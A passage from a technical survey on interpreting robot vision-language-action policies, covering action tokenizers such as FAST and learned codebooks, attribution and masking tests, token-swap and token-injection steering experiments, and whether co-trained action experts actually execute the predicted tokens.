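A masking test supported the result. Hiding the object changed a late internal representation by 5.6% of its size in the original policy and by 8.7% with *STAR*. Two controls instead hid scattered pixels or a background patch of similar area. Hiding the object had 1.8 times the effect of the stronger control in the original policy and 2.0 times with *STAR*. Attention maps looked almost the same with and without *STAR*, so they would not have revealed the difference.

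*See like a Robot* (2026) also combines action gradients with masking. Its policy receives the three-dimensional position of each pixel, and its maps show where a small shift in position would most change the action. Masking the positions of the robot and the target object lowered success, whereas moving the mask elsewhere left success at 51.5% and hiding the same number of random pixels left it at 52.5%. These controls matter because a gradient map alone doesn't show that the highlighted region affects the task.

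*TuringPAI* (2026) applies IG to a driving model's planned path of 72 points over six seconds. The resulting maps highlight objects such as the car ahead, a cyclist and a traffic signal. But they explain the path as a whole, and the evidence for them is a visual comparison of selected scenes.

### From one chunk to a whole episode

An input that changes the current movement may not matter to the task, because the robot can often correct itself later. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) instead measures an input's effect on final success. It divides one successful episode into phases wherever the executed actions change markedly, then moves each boundary to the nearest point where the policy generates a new chunk. Each phase has four inputs: a fixed camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. A block is one input in one phase.

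Kim and Park then replace the inputs in some blocks with neutral ones, such as an average image or an empty instruction, and rerun the whole episode. The robot reaches different states and receives new observations, so the effects of the change can build up. Each block's score is its Shapley value for success. Five phases and four inputs give 20 blocks, and testing every combination would take more than a million episodes. They instead sample 128 orderings of the blocks, which takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 episodes.

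OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous chunks of eight actions, was tested on 30 LIBERO tasks. In 25 of them, the most important input changed between neighbouring phases. On LIBERO-Goal, for example, the instruction's importance was clearest early on, while the wrist camera and the robot's state became more important later.

Kim and Park also compared their scores with Static Action Perturbation, which ranks blocks by how much replacing them immediately changes the action. They replaced the top-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success, then kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained:

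| Ranking method | Replacing the top blocks | Keeping only the top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Leaving out one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Static Action Perturbation | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Higher is better in both columns. IMPACT-VLA clearly outperformed comparing immediate actions, but the test somewhat favours it because IMPACT-VLA ranks blocks by success, which the test also measures. Simply leaving out one block at a time did about as well as IMPACT-VLA in the replacement test.

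In the episodes, a change in movement was also a poor proxy for a change in outcome. Kim and Park examined pairs of blocks in which a later input seemed to make up for an earlier one. In 62.5% of these pairs, the later input helped preserve success without bringing the hand back to its original path.

IMPACT-VLA can't trace an input's effect to a particular joint and timestep. Replacing its success score with a joint command would work only within the first chunk. After that, the altered and original episodes are in different states, so the same timestep no longer corresponds to the same situation in both.

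Within one chunk, four inputs give only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of original and neutral inputs, so 16 runs of a greedy policy would give exact Shapley values for every joint and timestep. At FAST's 750 milliseconds per chunk, this would take 12 seconds. The values would show, for example, how much the wrist camera contributed to closing the gripper at the third timestep, but not which part of the camera's image was responsible.

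## What happens to the movement when one token is changed?

The change in movement depends on whether the later tokens are kept or regenerated. A decode-only test swaps one token in a finished string and decodes the result with all the other tokens unchanged, which measures what the decoder does with that token. In a regeneration test, the policy generates everything after the swap again, so the test measures the decoder and the policy together. This is closer to what happens on a robot, where a different early token changes the later tokens the policy generates.

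The running example shows how far the two tests can diverge. Suppose the vocabulary contains an entry for (−4, 18), and someone puts it in place of B = (−4, −18). This reverses the gripper's coefficient on the slowest wave:

| Test | Token string | Gripper commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | −0.96, −1.01, 1.01, 0.96 |
| Decode-only | A, (−4, 18), C | 1.39, −0.04, 0.04, −1.39 |
| Regeneration | A, (−4, 18), (0, 0, 0, −8) | 0.96, 1.01, −1.01, −0.96 |

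In the decode-only test, C still adds the fast wave that sharpened the original switch, but the switch is now reversed, so the wave blurs it. The gripper command starts outside its normal range and then stays near the middle for two timesteps. A well-trained policy would probably generate (0, 0, 0, −8) after the new token, which gives a clean switch in the opposite direction. At the second timestep, the gripper command changes by 0.97 in the decode-only test and by 2.02 after regeneration.

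If v replaces token i of the string T, and D is the decoder, the two effects are

decode-only effect = D(T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁, v, Tᵢ₊₁, …, T_N) − D(T)

regeneration effect = E[D(T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁, v, new tokens)] − E[D(T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ, new tokens)]

where E averages over the continuations the policy might generate. The last term regenerates the continuation after the original token too, because a policy that samples its tokens would rarely write the same string twice. Without that term, ordinary sampling differences would count as effects of the swap.

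For FAST, the result of a decode-only test with tokens of equal length can be calculated without an experiment, as the difference between the two tokens' curves. Learned decoders have to be run. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports a decode-only test on 240 clips from 24 simulated tasks. Its decoder predicts how the visual features and depth of a scene will change over the next 8 to 32 frames. The test kept the current features and depth fixed and either removed the information in the action tokens or substituted another clip's tokens, without changing the shape of the token sequence. In the example shown, removal suppressed the predicted motion, and substitution produced changes that didn't match the clip. The decoder therefore uses its tokens, but the test replaced them together, so it doesn't measure the effect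 of a single token.

### What to control for

A token that replaces another in FAST must stand for the same number of integers, or every later value shifts to another joint or frequency. The released tokenizer merges bytes, and larger integers take more than one byte, so Lee and colleagues count integers by their leading bytes and ignore the continuation bytes.

An equal count may still not be enough. If the original token ends partway through an integer, the next token begins with the remaining bytes of that integer. A replacement that ends on a whole integer would leave those bytes without the first part of their integer. The replacement should therefore begin and end at the same points within an integer as the original. Learned tokenizers with a fixed number of codes avoid both problems.

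Both tests also need random replacements. Almost any swap changes the movement, so B can be said to control the gripper only if its replacement affects the gripper more than random tokens of the same length do. Several random draws are better than one because a single draw could decode to nearly the same movement. In the regeneration test, random replacements also show how much the policy's behaviour changes just because it receives a prefix it would never have generated.

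The decoded string also has to be valid, both before and after the swap. Zhan and colleagues tested a bucket-stacking FAST policy on 300 stretches of held-out demonstrations. Each chunk had 16 timesteps and 7 joints, so a valid string had to expand to 112 integers. All 300 strings encoded from the demonstrations decoded correctly. Of the 300 strings the policy generated with greedy decoding, 251 (84%) had the wrong number of integers, as did 263 of 300 (88%) with sampling. These failure rates are far above the few percent that users of other FAST policies have reported, so they may be specific to this policy or its training.

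As with blurred images, researchers have to count failed strings separately. Otherwise, a token that triggers the resting action Dong and colleagues describe appears to mean "stop", and a swap appears to have no effect when both strings fail.

Constrained decoding prevents failures, but Liu and colleagues note that it also changes what the policy can sample. In the regeneration test, replacing a token can leave only a few permitted ways to finish the string, and the constraint then causes some of the change in the movement. Running the same constraint with the original token and with random replacements helps separate the constraint's effect from the token's.

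### Steering a robot with injected tokens

*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, by Jason Chan and Jonathan Kao, reports the main regeneration experiment on a FAST policy. Their method, Token Steering, lets a person steer a robot in some direction while the policy handles the details. They used π0-FAST, trained on DROID, without further training. The policy controlled a Franka arm and gripper in chunks of 10 timesteps by 8 dimensions.

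The person presses a key for left, right, forward, back, up or down. The software turns the key into a hand velocity and uses the arm's geometry to calculate the joint velocities that would produce it. It then extends those velocities to a full chunk and encodes the chunk with FAST. It forces some of the resulting tokens into positions b to b + w − 1 of the policy's output, where b is the start index and w is the window, and the policy generates every other position.

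To find out how many tokens this takes, Chan and Kao put a bowl under the gripper and four coloured blocks around it. The instruction was to pick up "the block" and place it in the bowl, but it didn't specify which block. They injected the first 1, 2, 4 or 6 tokens of a command to move towards one of the blocks at 1 metre per second, and kept doing so for one second. A complete command had 8 to 36 tokens, including two end markers.

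| Tokens injected | Arm took the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the hand travelled, averaged over successful trials. It fell as the window grew, and Chan and Kao saw the arm overshoot the block with larger windows. They conclude that small windows give the policy more opportunity to refine the movement. The clearest comparison is between two and four tokens, because both settings succeeded in every trial, whereas the average for one token covers only the 38% of trials that reached the right block.

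The 38% success rate is weak evidence that a single token steers the arm at all. With four blocks and equally many trials per direction, a policy that ignored the injected token would still take the intended block 25% of the time, whichever block it preferred. The four success rates are consistent with 16 trials per setting, with 6, 16, 16 and 15 successes. If there were 16 trials, a policy that ignored the token would succeed at least 6 times in about 19% of such experiments. The experiment had no condition with zero tokens or with random ones, which would have settled whether a single token has an effect.

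The 100% result is the combined effect of the two injected tokens. Adding the second token after the first raises the result by 62 percentage points, but the second token might do much less after a token that the policy generated itself. Measuring its separate effect would require injecting it alone.

The outcome also spans much more than one chunk. DROID robots receive 15 commands per second, so a chunk of 10 timesteps lasts two thirds of a second, and a one-second injection must affect at least two chunks. Once the hand has moved towards a block, that block appears closer in the next camera image, and the policy may choose it because it is closer. An injection that moves the hand only slightly could therefore determine which block the arm takes without controlling most of its path.

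### Did the later tokens have anything to convey?

Chan and Kao next kept the window at two tokens and moved the start index from 0 to 3. The arm picked up the intended block less often as the injection moved later in the string, but it still usually placed some block in the bowl. They conclude that low-frequency tokens shape the overall movement, while higher-frequency tokens mainly affect local details.

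Another possible explanation is the content of the injected chunk. Chan and Kao write that they "padded" the joint velocity to the length of the chunk, which probably means they repeated it at all ten timesteps. The DCT of a repeated value has one nonzero coefficient, on the constant wave, and the other nine are zero. For a joint with a normalized velocity of 0.5, the nonzero coefficient is √10 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58, which FAST scales and rounds to 16.

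Because Pertsch and colleagues list the lowest frequency of every dimension first, the row for the whole chunk begins with eight average velocities, followed by 72 zeros. All the information about direction is in the tokens for those first eight integers. Any later token contains only zeros, so injecting it could hardly steer the arm left or right, even if the policy were highly sensitive to high-frequency tokens. (If "padded" meant adding zeros after one timestep of movement, the direction would be spread over all the frequencies and this objection would not apply.)

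The start index may not have reached the higher frequencies, because the injected tokens came from the first five positions of the steering string. If each of those tokens stands for one or two integers, they cover little more than the eight averages, and a later start index mostly means starting at a later joint. A sideways movement of the hand depends heavily on the arm's base joint, which would normally come first in the row.

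The injected values could also have ended up at the wrong joints. With a start index of 2, the policy generates the first two tokens itself. If those tokens contain five integers and the first two tokens of the steering string contain three, every injected value lands two places late. A velocity meant for the fourth joint would then go to the sixth.

Part of Chan and Kao's conclusion also follows from the transform. Their commands are velocities, so a joint's net movement over a full chunk depends only on its constant wave. This would be true even if the policy ignored the injected tokens when generating the rest of the string, but it holds only if the robot executes the whole chunk. In the first five of ten timesteps, a coefficient on the slowest non-constant wave moves the joint 90% as far as an equal coefficient on the constant wave, and an equal coefficient on the fastest wave moves it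 14% as far.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting directional information into the later tokens. For example, it could change the base joint's constant coefficient by 16 in some trials and its coefficient on the slowest non-constant wave by 16 in others. Because the DCT is orthonormal, both changes would alter the chunk by the same sum of squares before any regeneration. The robot would execute five timesteps, and the sign of the change would determine whether the arm first went left or right. Each value would have to end up at its intended joint and frequency, and each condition would need random replacements of the same length for comparison.

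If the arm then followed the later tokens about as well as the early ones, the original decline came from injecting empty tokens. If it still didn't follow them, even though the decoded movement was nearly the same size, that would support Chan and Kao's reading. Repeating the test on faster waves would show where the influence fades, and the decode-only movement would give a baseline for how much fading to expect.

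### What the policy does after an injection

A policy might behave badly after tokens that it would not have chosen. Chan and Kao looked for one sign of this, a collapse in the variety of its later tokens. They scattered blocks at random in 20 scenes, injected two tokens for each of four directions, and measured the entropy of every later token's distribution:

H = −Σ p log p, over all tokens in the vocabulary

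If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06.

Over the 80 trials, entropy was low for the token right after the injection, rose considerably after that, and fell again late in the string. Chan and Kao interpret this as a brief disturbance followed by recovery. Without the same measurement on strings with no injection, it is hard to tell whether the injection caused the dip, since the third token might be predictable anyway. High entropy isn't clearly a good sign either, because a confused policy also spreads its probability over many tokens.

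The variation between scenes is more informative because it suggests that the policy was still responding to the images. The policy continued the same two steering tokens differently in different scenes.

Injection could also correct a wrong choice of object. When the objects were a cube and a longer block in each of two colours, π0-FAST never succeeded if the instruction named the green cube or the blue longer block. Steering towards the named object raised success to 100% in both cases, and fewer than a quarter of the episodes' tokens were steering tokens.

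Seven people then used the method on two household tasks, with windows of four tokens and a speed of 0.5 metres per second. In one task, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. The policy succeeded in 10.0% of trials on its own and in 72.5% with steering, and the median completion time fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the other task, the robot had to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate to hold one of them temporarily. Each of the three sponge movements earned a third of the credit, and steering raised the score from 16.7% to 93.8%. The policy never completed the swap on its own. π0-FAST has no memory of earlier observations, so the user had to keep track of where each sponge belonged.

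These large improvements are good evidence that token injection is a useful way to control a robot, but much weaker evidence about what the tokens mean. A user who sees the arm go slightly wrong can press another key, so steering can work well even if the effect of each injection is imprecise. Chan and Kao also suggest that direct control with the same keys would probably have slammed the drawer, whereas the policy slowed the arm down. Comparing the two directly would show how much the policy's own tokens contributed.

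### Token strings that no demonstration produces

With learned codes, a swap may also produce a string that the decoder has never had to handle. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen and colleagues examined this for 22 learned tokenizers, which combined three network designs with five ways of choosing codes, including plain VQ, residual VQ and FSQ. Another of the five, QinCo, generates the codebook at each level from the codes already chosen, so the same token number can stand for different vectors after different prefixes.

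In the main experiments, each tokenizer turned 8 timesteps into 8 codes, with 128 possible values for each. This allows 128⁸ (about 7 × 10¹⁶) strings, while the Robomimic training data contain only about 180,000 distinct chunks when binned. Changing one code will therefore almost always give a string that the encoder never produced from the demonstrations.

Policies also produce such strings. To measure how often, Chen and colleagues paired every tokenizer with a separate policy for each of three Robomimic tasks, which gave 66 combinations. In two combinations, the tokenizer had collapsed to two different strings. In the other 64, the policy's greedy prediction on held-out data matched the demonstration's full string at most 3.8% of the time.

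Chen and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar strings are necessarily bad by allowing the policy to choose only tokens that kept its string identical to the beginning of some training string. The error of the decoded movements rose in 64 of the 66 combinations. Success fell in 53 and improved in 11, with average losses of 15 to 20 percentage points depending on the task. Strings that never occurred in training were often better than the nearest permitted alternatives.

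To explain when a wrong token does harm, Chen and colleagues split the policy's expected error into two parts:

expected error = (contribution from matches) + (1 − p) × M

The probability that the policy outputs exactly the demonstration's string is p, and M is the average error when it doesn't. If p is 0.04, matching strings have an error of 0.02, and M is 0.10, then the overall average error is 0.04 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.097, nearly all of it from mismatches. Training the tokenizer to reconstruct movements reduces the error of matches, and training the policy makes mismatches rarer, but neither directly reduces M.

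In the benign mismatches described earlier, the policy outputs the string for a nearby demonstrated movement A′ instead of the intended movement A. The decoded error is then at most the reconstruction error for A′ plus the distance between A′ and A. If these are 0.02 and 0.03, the decoded error is at most 0.05.

No such bound applies to uncontrolled mismatches. Chen and colleagues prove this by taking any decoder and adding a large constant to its output for every string that the encoder never produces from the training data. This changes neither the reconstruction loss, which never involves those strings, nor the policy's loss, which doesn't involve the decoder. But the movements decoded from those strings can be arbitrarily far from the right ones. Real decoders are unlikely to err this badly, and many uncontrolled mismatches evidently decode to useful movements.

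Unfamiliar strings also make a decode-only test harder to interpret. If changing one code makes the arm jerk upward, the code may normally contribute to upward movement, or the decoder may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar combination. A regeneration test partly avoids this problem because the policy can generate later codes that fit the replacement, but the resulting string may still be unfamiliar.

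Even a reliable change in the movement may be too small to matter to the task. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the position and rotation commands of a policy without action tokens. Noise of up to 0.07 in either direction, an average error of about 0.03 over all seven dimensions, left success close to its normal level on all three Robomimic tasks. Noise of up to 0.30 cut success to 64.3% on the easiest task and 2.7% on the hardest. A token swap that changes commands by less than 0.03 on average would probably not affect success on these tasks, although a steady error in one direction can do more harm than random noise of the same size.

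### Training the decoder to tolerate wrong codes

Chen and colleagues propose ProAct, a training method meant to make codes easier to predict and mistakes less harmful. To make codes easier to predict, Token Balance Regularization rescales the tokenizer's gradients so that a few high-variance features don't dominate its learning. This should put typical movements farther from the boundaries where their codes would change, so that similar demonstrations more often receive the same code.

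The part that matters most for interventions is Token Perturbation. During tokenizer training, about a tenth of the chunks in each batch have some of their codes replaced before decoding. For Robomimic and LIBERO, training starts by replacing every code in a selected chunk with one drawn at random from the 15 nearest candidates. By the end, it replaces each code with a probability of one half, drawing from the nearest eight. The decoder still has to reproduce the original movement A from the altered string C′:

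loss = distance between A and D(C′)

The decoder therefore learns to give similar movements for neighbouring codes, including in combinations that the encoder would not have produced.

In simulation, ProAct raised the success rate by an average of 10.4 percentage points when the robot executed four timesteps before predicting again, and by 11.3 points when it executed eight. These averages exclude two tokenizers that had failed completely without ProAct. The gains were largest for the QinCo tokenizers, at 20 to 23 points. This fits the method's purpose, because in QinCo an early mistake changes the codebook for every later code.

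With a VLA on LIBERO, average success over eight tokenizers rose from 26.2% to 48.1%, although the training budget was too small for the models to converge. On a real UR5 arm stacking blocks and hanging cups, successes rose from 56 to 166 out of 300, a gain of 36.7 percentage points.

The gains were not universal. On RoboTwin, success with one residual tokenizer fell from 54.7% to 22.0% when the robot executed eight timesteps at a time. Chen and colleagues trained each tokenizer once and, in the main comparison, each policy once. When they retrained policies ten times for two of the tokenizers, success on the hardest Robomimic task differed by 14 to 17 points between the best and worst runs. The averages over many tokenizers are therefore much more reliable than any single comparison.

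They also tested whether Token Perturbation reduces the decoded error when the policy's string differs from the demonstration's. For each held-out observation, they sampled up to 2,048 strings from the policy and recorded the largest error among the mismatches. Adding Token Perturbation to tokenizers that already used the balancing method lowered this worst error by 0.031 on average and the error of the greedy prediction by 0.009. The worst error fell in 61 of 66 combinations. For plain VQ, however, both errors rose slightly.

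### Weaker effects that are easier to trust

Chen and colleagues use a training objective called Token Perturbation, which trains the decoder to produce the same movement when a nearby code replaces the original. A decode-only swap between nearby codes should therefore change the movement less than it would in an ordinary tokenizer, although they did not test single-token interventions.

The effect that remains should be safer to interpret. An ordinary decoder isn't trained on strings with a wrong code, so a large response to a swap may be an accident of how the network extrapolates. ProAct trains the decoder on many altered strings, so if a swap still changes the movement, the change is more likely to reflect a difference between codes that the decoder had to preserve. A swap is also less likely to send a real robot somewhere dangerous, though it is still necessary to test swaps offline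 first.

This protection covers only the kind of replacement used in training. A code for reaching right may be far from a code for reaching left, and Token Perturbation does not train the decoder to tolerate swaps between such distant codes. When Chen and colleagues instead trained on the worst of eight altered strings each time, success rates were 1 to 4 points lower than with a single random draw. They suggest that severe changes may produce a string for a different movement, and that forcing the decoder to return the original movement then blurs distinctions it should keep. Even the standard method loses some precision, since reconstruction error on Robomimic rose for 18 of the 22 tokenizers.

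In a tokenizer trained this way, a small effect from changing one code is also weaker evidence that the code is unimportant. Suppose a decoder averages four codes that each stand for a velocity of 0.6. Changing one to 0.4 lowers the command by only 0.05, while changing all four lowers it by 0.2. The codes contribute equally, but changing only one doesn't show how much they control together. Replacing groups of codes, and comparing the result with random replacements at the same codebook distance, would distinguish an irrelevant code from one for which the decoder has learned to use other codes as backups.

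## Do the predicted tokens always decide what the robot does?

Many recent VLAs learn to predict action tokens during training but don't turn those predictions into commands at run time. A second network produces the movement as continuous numbers, so a token can have a precise meaning and still have no effect on the robot.

### Tokens as training targets

Liu and colleagues call this arrangement token co-training. The model's vision-language backbone learns to predict the action tokens of each demonstration. A separate network, the action expert, learns to generate the same movements as continuous commands, taking its information about the scene from the backbone's internal states. At run time, the backbone processes the images and instruction, the software discards any action-token predictions, and the expert generates the chunk.

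The expert usually uses flow matching, which starts from random noise and adjusts all the commands in the chunk over a few steps towards a plausible movement. During training, the network receives a demonstrated chunk blended with noise and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the original chunk.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, combined the two objectives in one loss:

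loss = −Σ log p(T_i | T_<i, o) + α · ‖(ω − A) − f(A_τ, τ, o)‖², where A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ω

The first term trains the token predictions, including any text the model is trained to write. In the second term, A is the demonstrated chunk, ω is the noise, τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of the two, f is the expert's prediction, and α is the weight of the flow term. Suppose a demonstrated command is 0.56 and the noise is −0.44. At τ = 0.5, the expert receives 0.06 and should predict −0.44 − 0.56 = −1. At run time, π0.5 takes ten steps. If each step subtracts a tenth of a correct prediction, the command rises from −0.44 to 0.56.

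Black and colleagues first trained π0.5 for 280,000 steps with α = 0, so at that stage the model could act only through FAST tokens. They then added the expert and trained both parts for another 80,000 steps with α = 10.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a single training stage and blocked the expert's gradients from reaching the backbone, because the expert starts with random weights and its gradients can damage what the backbone has learned from web images and text. The flow term therefore updates only the expert, while the backbone learns about movement from the action tokens. Both models also use an attention mask that keeps the FAST tokens and the continuous commands from attending to each other.

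The tokens are useful even though the robot never executes them. In a table-clearing test, the original π0, which learns only from the flow term, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well as the insulated model. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with binning as the training target, the robot did worse than with FAST but better than with continuous training alone. The choice of tokenizer can therefore affect a robot's behaviour even if the tokenizer's decoder never runs.

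### Which models execute their tokens

π0-FAST generates tokens and decodes them into the commands it executes. So does *FASTer*, although its tokens come from a small network that is also called an action expert. That name alone doesn't tell a reader whether a model's output is continuous. Among the 2026 models, ActionPiece executes decoded tokens too.

π0.5 after its second training stage and models trained with Knowledge Insulation execute the expert's output instead. Several 2026 systems follow them. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, learns from FAST tokens first and then gets a flow-matching expert, partly because its developers found that decoded tokens lost the smoothness laboratory work requires. *FineART* (2026) does much the same for two-armed robots. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) switches off both the token predictor and the tokenizer at run time. *MolmoAct2* (2026) also trains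 on both kinds of action, but in its LIBERO tests, blocking the expert's gradients gave slightly worse results than letting them through. Co-training therefore doesn't always include insulation.

In some designs, tokens only partly determine what the robot does. TokenPB uses token probabilities to choose among the expert's candidate movements. The backbone in *CAC-VLA* (2026) predicts the continuous vectors behind OAT's tokens. These vectors guide the expert, and no decoder turns them into commands. Lian and colleagues describe HybridVLA as combining token predictions with continuous ones.

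According to *Physical AI*, systems are starting to use tokens for learning and continuous generation for control, but the matter isn't settled. *NAT* (Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang, 2026) compared acting through its learned tokens with acting through a flow-matching expert and found similar success on LIBERO, though not on every benchmark.

### An explanation of a movement that never happened

In a co-trained model, even a perfect attribution to an action token explains only a prediction that the robot didn't execute. Suppose the backbone predicts B = (−4, −18) from the running example. A correct heat map might show that the edge of a cup made the backbone predict the gripper's switch. The expert could still generate a chunk in which the gripper doesn't move, and the heat map wouldn't show this.

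Chan and Kao steered π0-FAST by injecting action tokens, but the same injection would do nothing to π0.5, because its expert can't attend to those tokens. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty of π0-FAST's tokens to predict when the robot needs human help. In a co-trained model, it would measure uncertainty about a movement the robot isn't going to make. Changing activations inside the backbone, as Häon and colleagues did, is more likely to work because the expert receives information from those activations.

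Text tokens are an exception. Before each movement, π0.5 writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then generates commands for that subtask. An attribution to the word "plate" therefore explains something that can change the movement.

An action-token attribution may still be informative about a co-trained model, because the token predictor and the expert share a backbone and learn from the same demonstrations. It is reasonable to expect them to agree much of the time, but how often they do has to be measured.

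### Comparing the decoded chunk with the executed one

The test needs a model whose token predictor still works after all its training, since fine-tuning with the flow term alone could make the predictor's actions differ from the expert's. For each of several thousand observations, one would sample and decode some token strings, sample the same number of action chunks from the expert, and compare the two groups. The token predictor and the expert should receive the same subtask text.

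Comparing one chunk with one other would be misleading. Suppose the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and both outputs have learned this perfectly. Because each makes its own random choice, they will disagree in half of all cases. A better measure subtracts the variation within each group:

gap = 2 · mean‖X − Y‖ − mean‖X − X′‖ − mean‖Y − Y′‖

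Here X and X′ are chunks decoded from two token strings, and Y and Y′ are two chunks from the expert. If left is a command of −0.5 and right is 0.5, and the tokens and the expert each go left half the time and right half the time, all three means are 0.5 and the gap is 0. If the tokens always go left and the expert always goes right, the gap is 2.

Some of the gap will come from the tokenizer's rounding, and encoding and decoding the expert's chunks shows how much. Malformed FAST strings need a separate count. Gripper errors do too, because an average over all the joints could hide a missed grasp. The observations should include frames from the demonstrations, unfamiliar scenes, and states the robot reaches while the expert is in control.

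Even a gap of zero wouldn't fully justify using token attributions to explain the executed movement, because the two outputs could agree for different reasons. For example, the tokens could depend on the cup while the expert's output depends on the position of the arm. One would also have to blur the cup and check that both chunks change in the same way.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest evidence comes from TokenPB. Zhao and colleagues added noise to all but one of the expert's candidate chunks, and at a noise level of 10%, the token probabilities identified the clean chunk almost every time. On LIBERO's long tasks, the chosen chunk also got closer to the demonstrated movement as the number of candidates grew. The backbone can evidently recognize a good movement by the expert, but these results don't show it would have generated the same one. The similar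 success rates that Jawaid and colleagues found don't show this either, because two different movements can both complete a task.

### Patching the continuous network

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying the expert itself. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this for π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which also generates actions by flow matching. They took 10,000 timesteps from LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", replacing a noun with an absent object, or deleting the whole text.

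Activation patching directly measures how much a layer matters. It runs the model on the original instruction and on the altered one, saving the internal activations from both, then repeats the altered run with the original activation inserted at one layer. The layer's effect is the resulting change in an output score, here the flow-matching loss. The method requires a separate run for each layer and position.

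Wulff and Cangelosi therefore relied mainly on attribution patching and used activation patching to check selected layers. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient:

estimated effect = (original activation − altered activation) · gradient of the score in the altered run

Attribution patching covers every layer with two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the score changes along a straight line between the two activations, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the score is tanh(a)², and a is 0 in the original run and 3 in the altered one. Activation patching gives the true change, −0.99, but attribution patching gives −0.06 because the curve is almost flat at 3.

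In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching and activation patching agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946 across the layers and alterations tested. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agreement was especially poor for instructions with a changed direction. In several of π0.5's layers, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 for these instructions, while activation patching found much larger effects with the opposite sign. Leaving them out raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to only 0.251.

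In π0.5, the expert receives language through attention layers it shares with the backbone, while GR00T N1.7 has dedicated layers for this. Wulff and Cangelosi hypothesize that this difference may be linked to their result, but the models also differ in many other ways. At least for π0.5, a map of important layers based only on gradients needs to be checked with activation patching.

The study measures whether language affects the expert's output, not whether the expert interprets it correctly. The loss always compares the output with the original demonstration, so a robot that correctly obeyed a new instruction to go right would get a high loss if the demonstration went left. The loss also combines all the joints and timesteps. Using one decoded command as the score instead would give a result closer to the attributions discussed earlier, and would not involve a tokenizer.

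### How much the instruction contributes

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models on robots and in simulation. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They also estimated how much the instruction tokens contributed to the expert's computation. For each input token, they added up what it passed to the expert through attention over all layers, then divided the size of that sum by the total for all input tokens.

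| Model and setting | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object | Instruction's share of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 13.0% | 86.5% | 25.6–27.9% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 1.3% | 96.5% | 18.5–23.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 13.5% |

On LIBERO, the object choices come from the Object tasks, while the shares cover all four task groups. Jiang and colleagues conclude that instruction tokens contribute weakly compared with images or the robot's own state.

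The shares are harder to interpret than the behavioural result. An instruction has far fewer tokens than the camera images, so a quarter of the total may be a lot per token. On the real robots, GR00T N1.7 had the larger share but followed the new instruction less often. A small share can also matter a lot. On the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, π0.5's instruction share was about 1.7%, yet replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut its success from 72.8% to 48.9% in the standard scenes. On LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks share similar scenes, the same change cut success from 98.0% to 11.7%. Both models evidently use language, but they often follow the scene when it strongly suggests a familiar task.

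A linear classifier could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the models' activations at the instruction tokens. This is unsurprising, since those tokens include the object's name, but it rules out the possibility that the backbone had lost the information before the expert could use it.

These scenes would be good for comparing decoded and executed chunks. Jiang and colleagues' simulated set has ten scenes with five alternative objects each, which gives 50 changed instructions. If π0.5's tokens decoded to a reach for the newly named object while its expert reached for the old one, a token heat map could correctly highlight the new object even though the robot would not reach for it.

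## Can a tokenizer keep each token tied to one moment or joint?

Binning already does this, but it needs hundreds of tokens for a long chunk. Several newer tokenizers restore part of the correspondence with much shorter strings. They don't all restore the same part, so it helps to keep four properties apart:

| Property | Meaning | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal locality | Changing a token changes the movement only within a short span of time | Explaining what the robot responded to at a given moment |
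| Separation of joints | A token affects one joint or a small group of joints | Editing the gripper without disturbing the arm |
| Coarse-to-fine order | Early tokens set the broad movement and later ones correct it | Finding where the policy committed to a direction |
| Nearness | Similar movements get similar codes | Judging whether a wrong token matters |

A tokenizer can have any of these properties without the others. The first token of a binned string sets the first joint at the first timestep, so it is perfectly local but carries little information about the rest of the movement. In the running example, FAST's token A sets the average level of the joint and the gripper over the whole chunk, so it is coarse but not local.

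### Splines in place of waves

Like FAST, BEAST stores weights on fixed curves, but its curves are short. It describes each path with a B-spline, a smooth curve made by adding up overlapping bumps, each with a weight called a control point. According to Dong and colleagues, BEAST fits B-splines to a chunk, rounds the control points and keeps them in time order.

Suppose a chunk has 16 timesteps, numbered from 0, and a new bump begins every two timesteps. In a cubic spline, the most common kind, each bump then has seven nonzero values: 0.021, 0.167, 0.479, 0.667, 0.479, 0.167 and 0.021. Raising the weight of the bump centred on timestep 7 by 0.3 changes the path very differently from raising FAST's coefficient on the slowest wave by 0.3:

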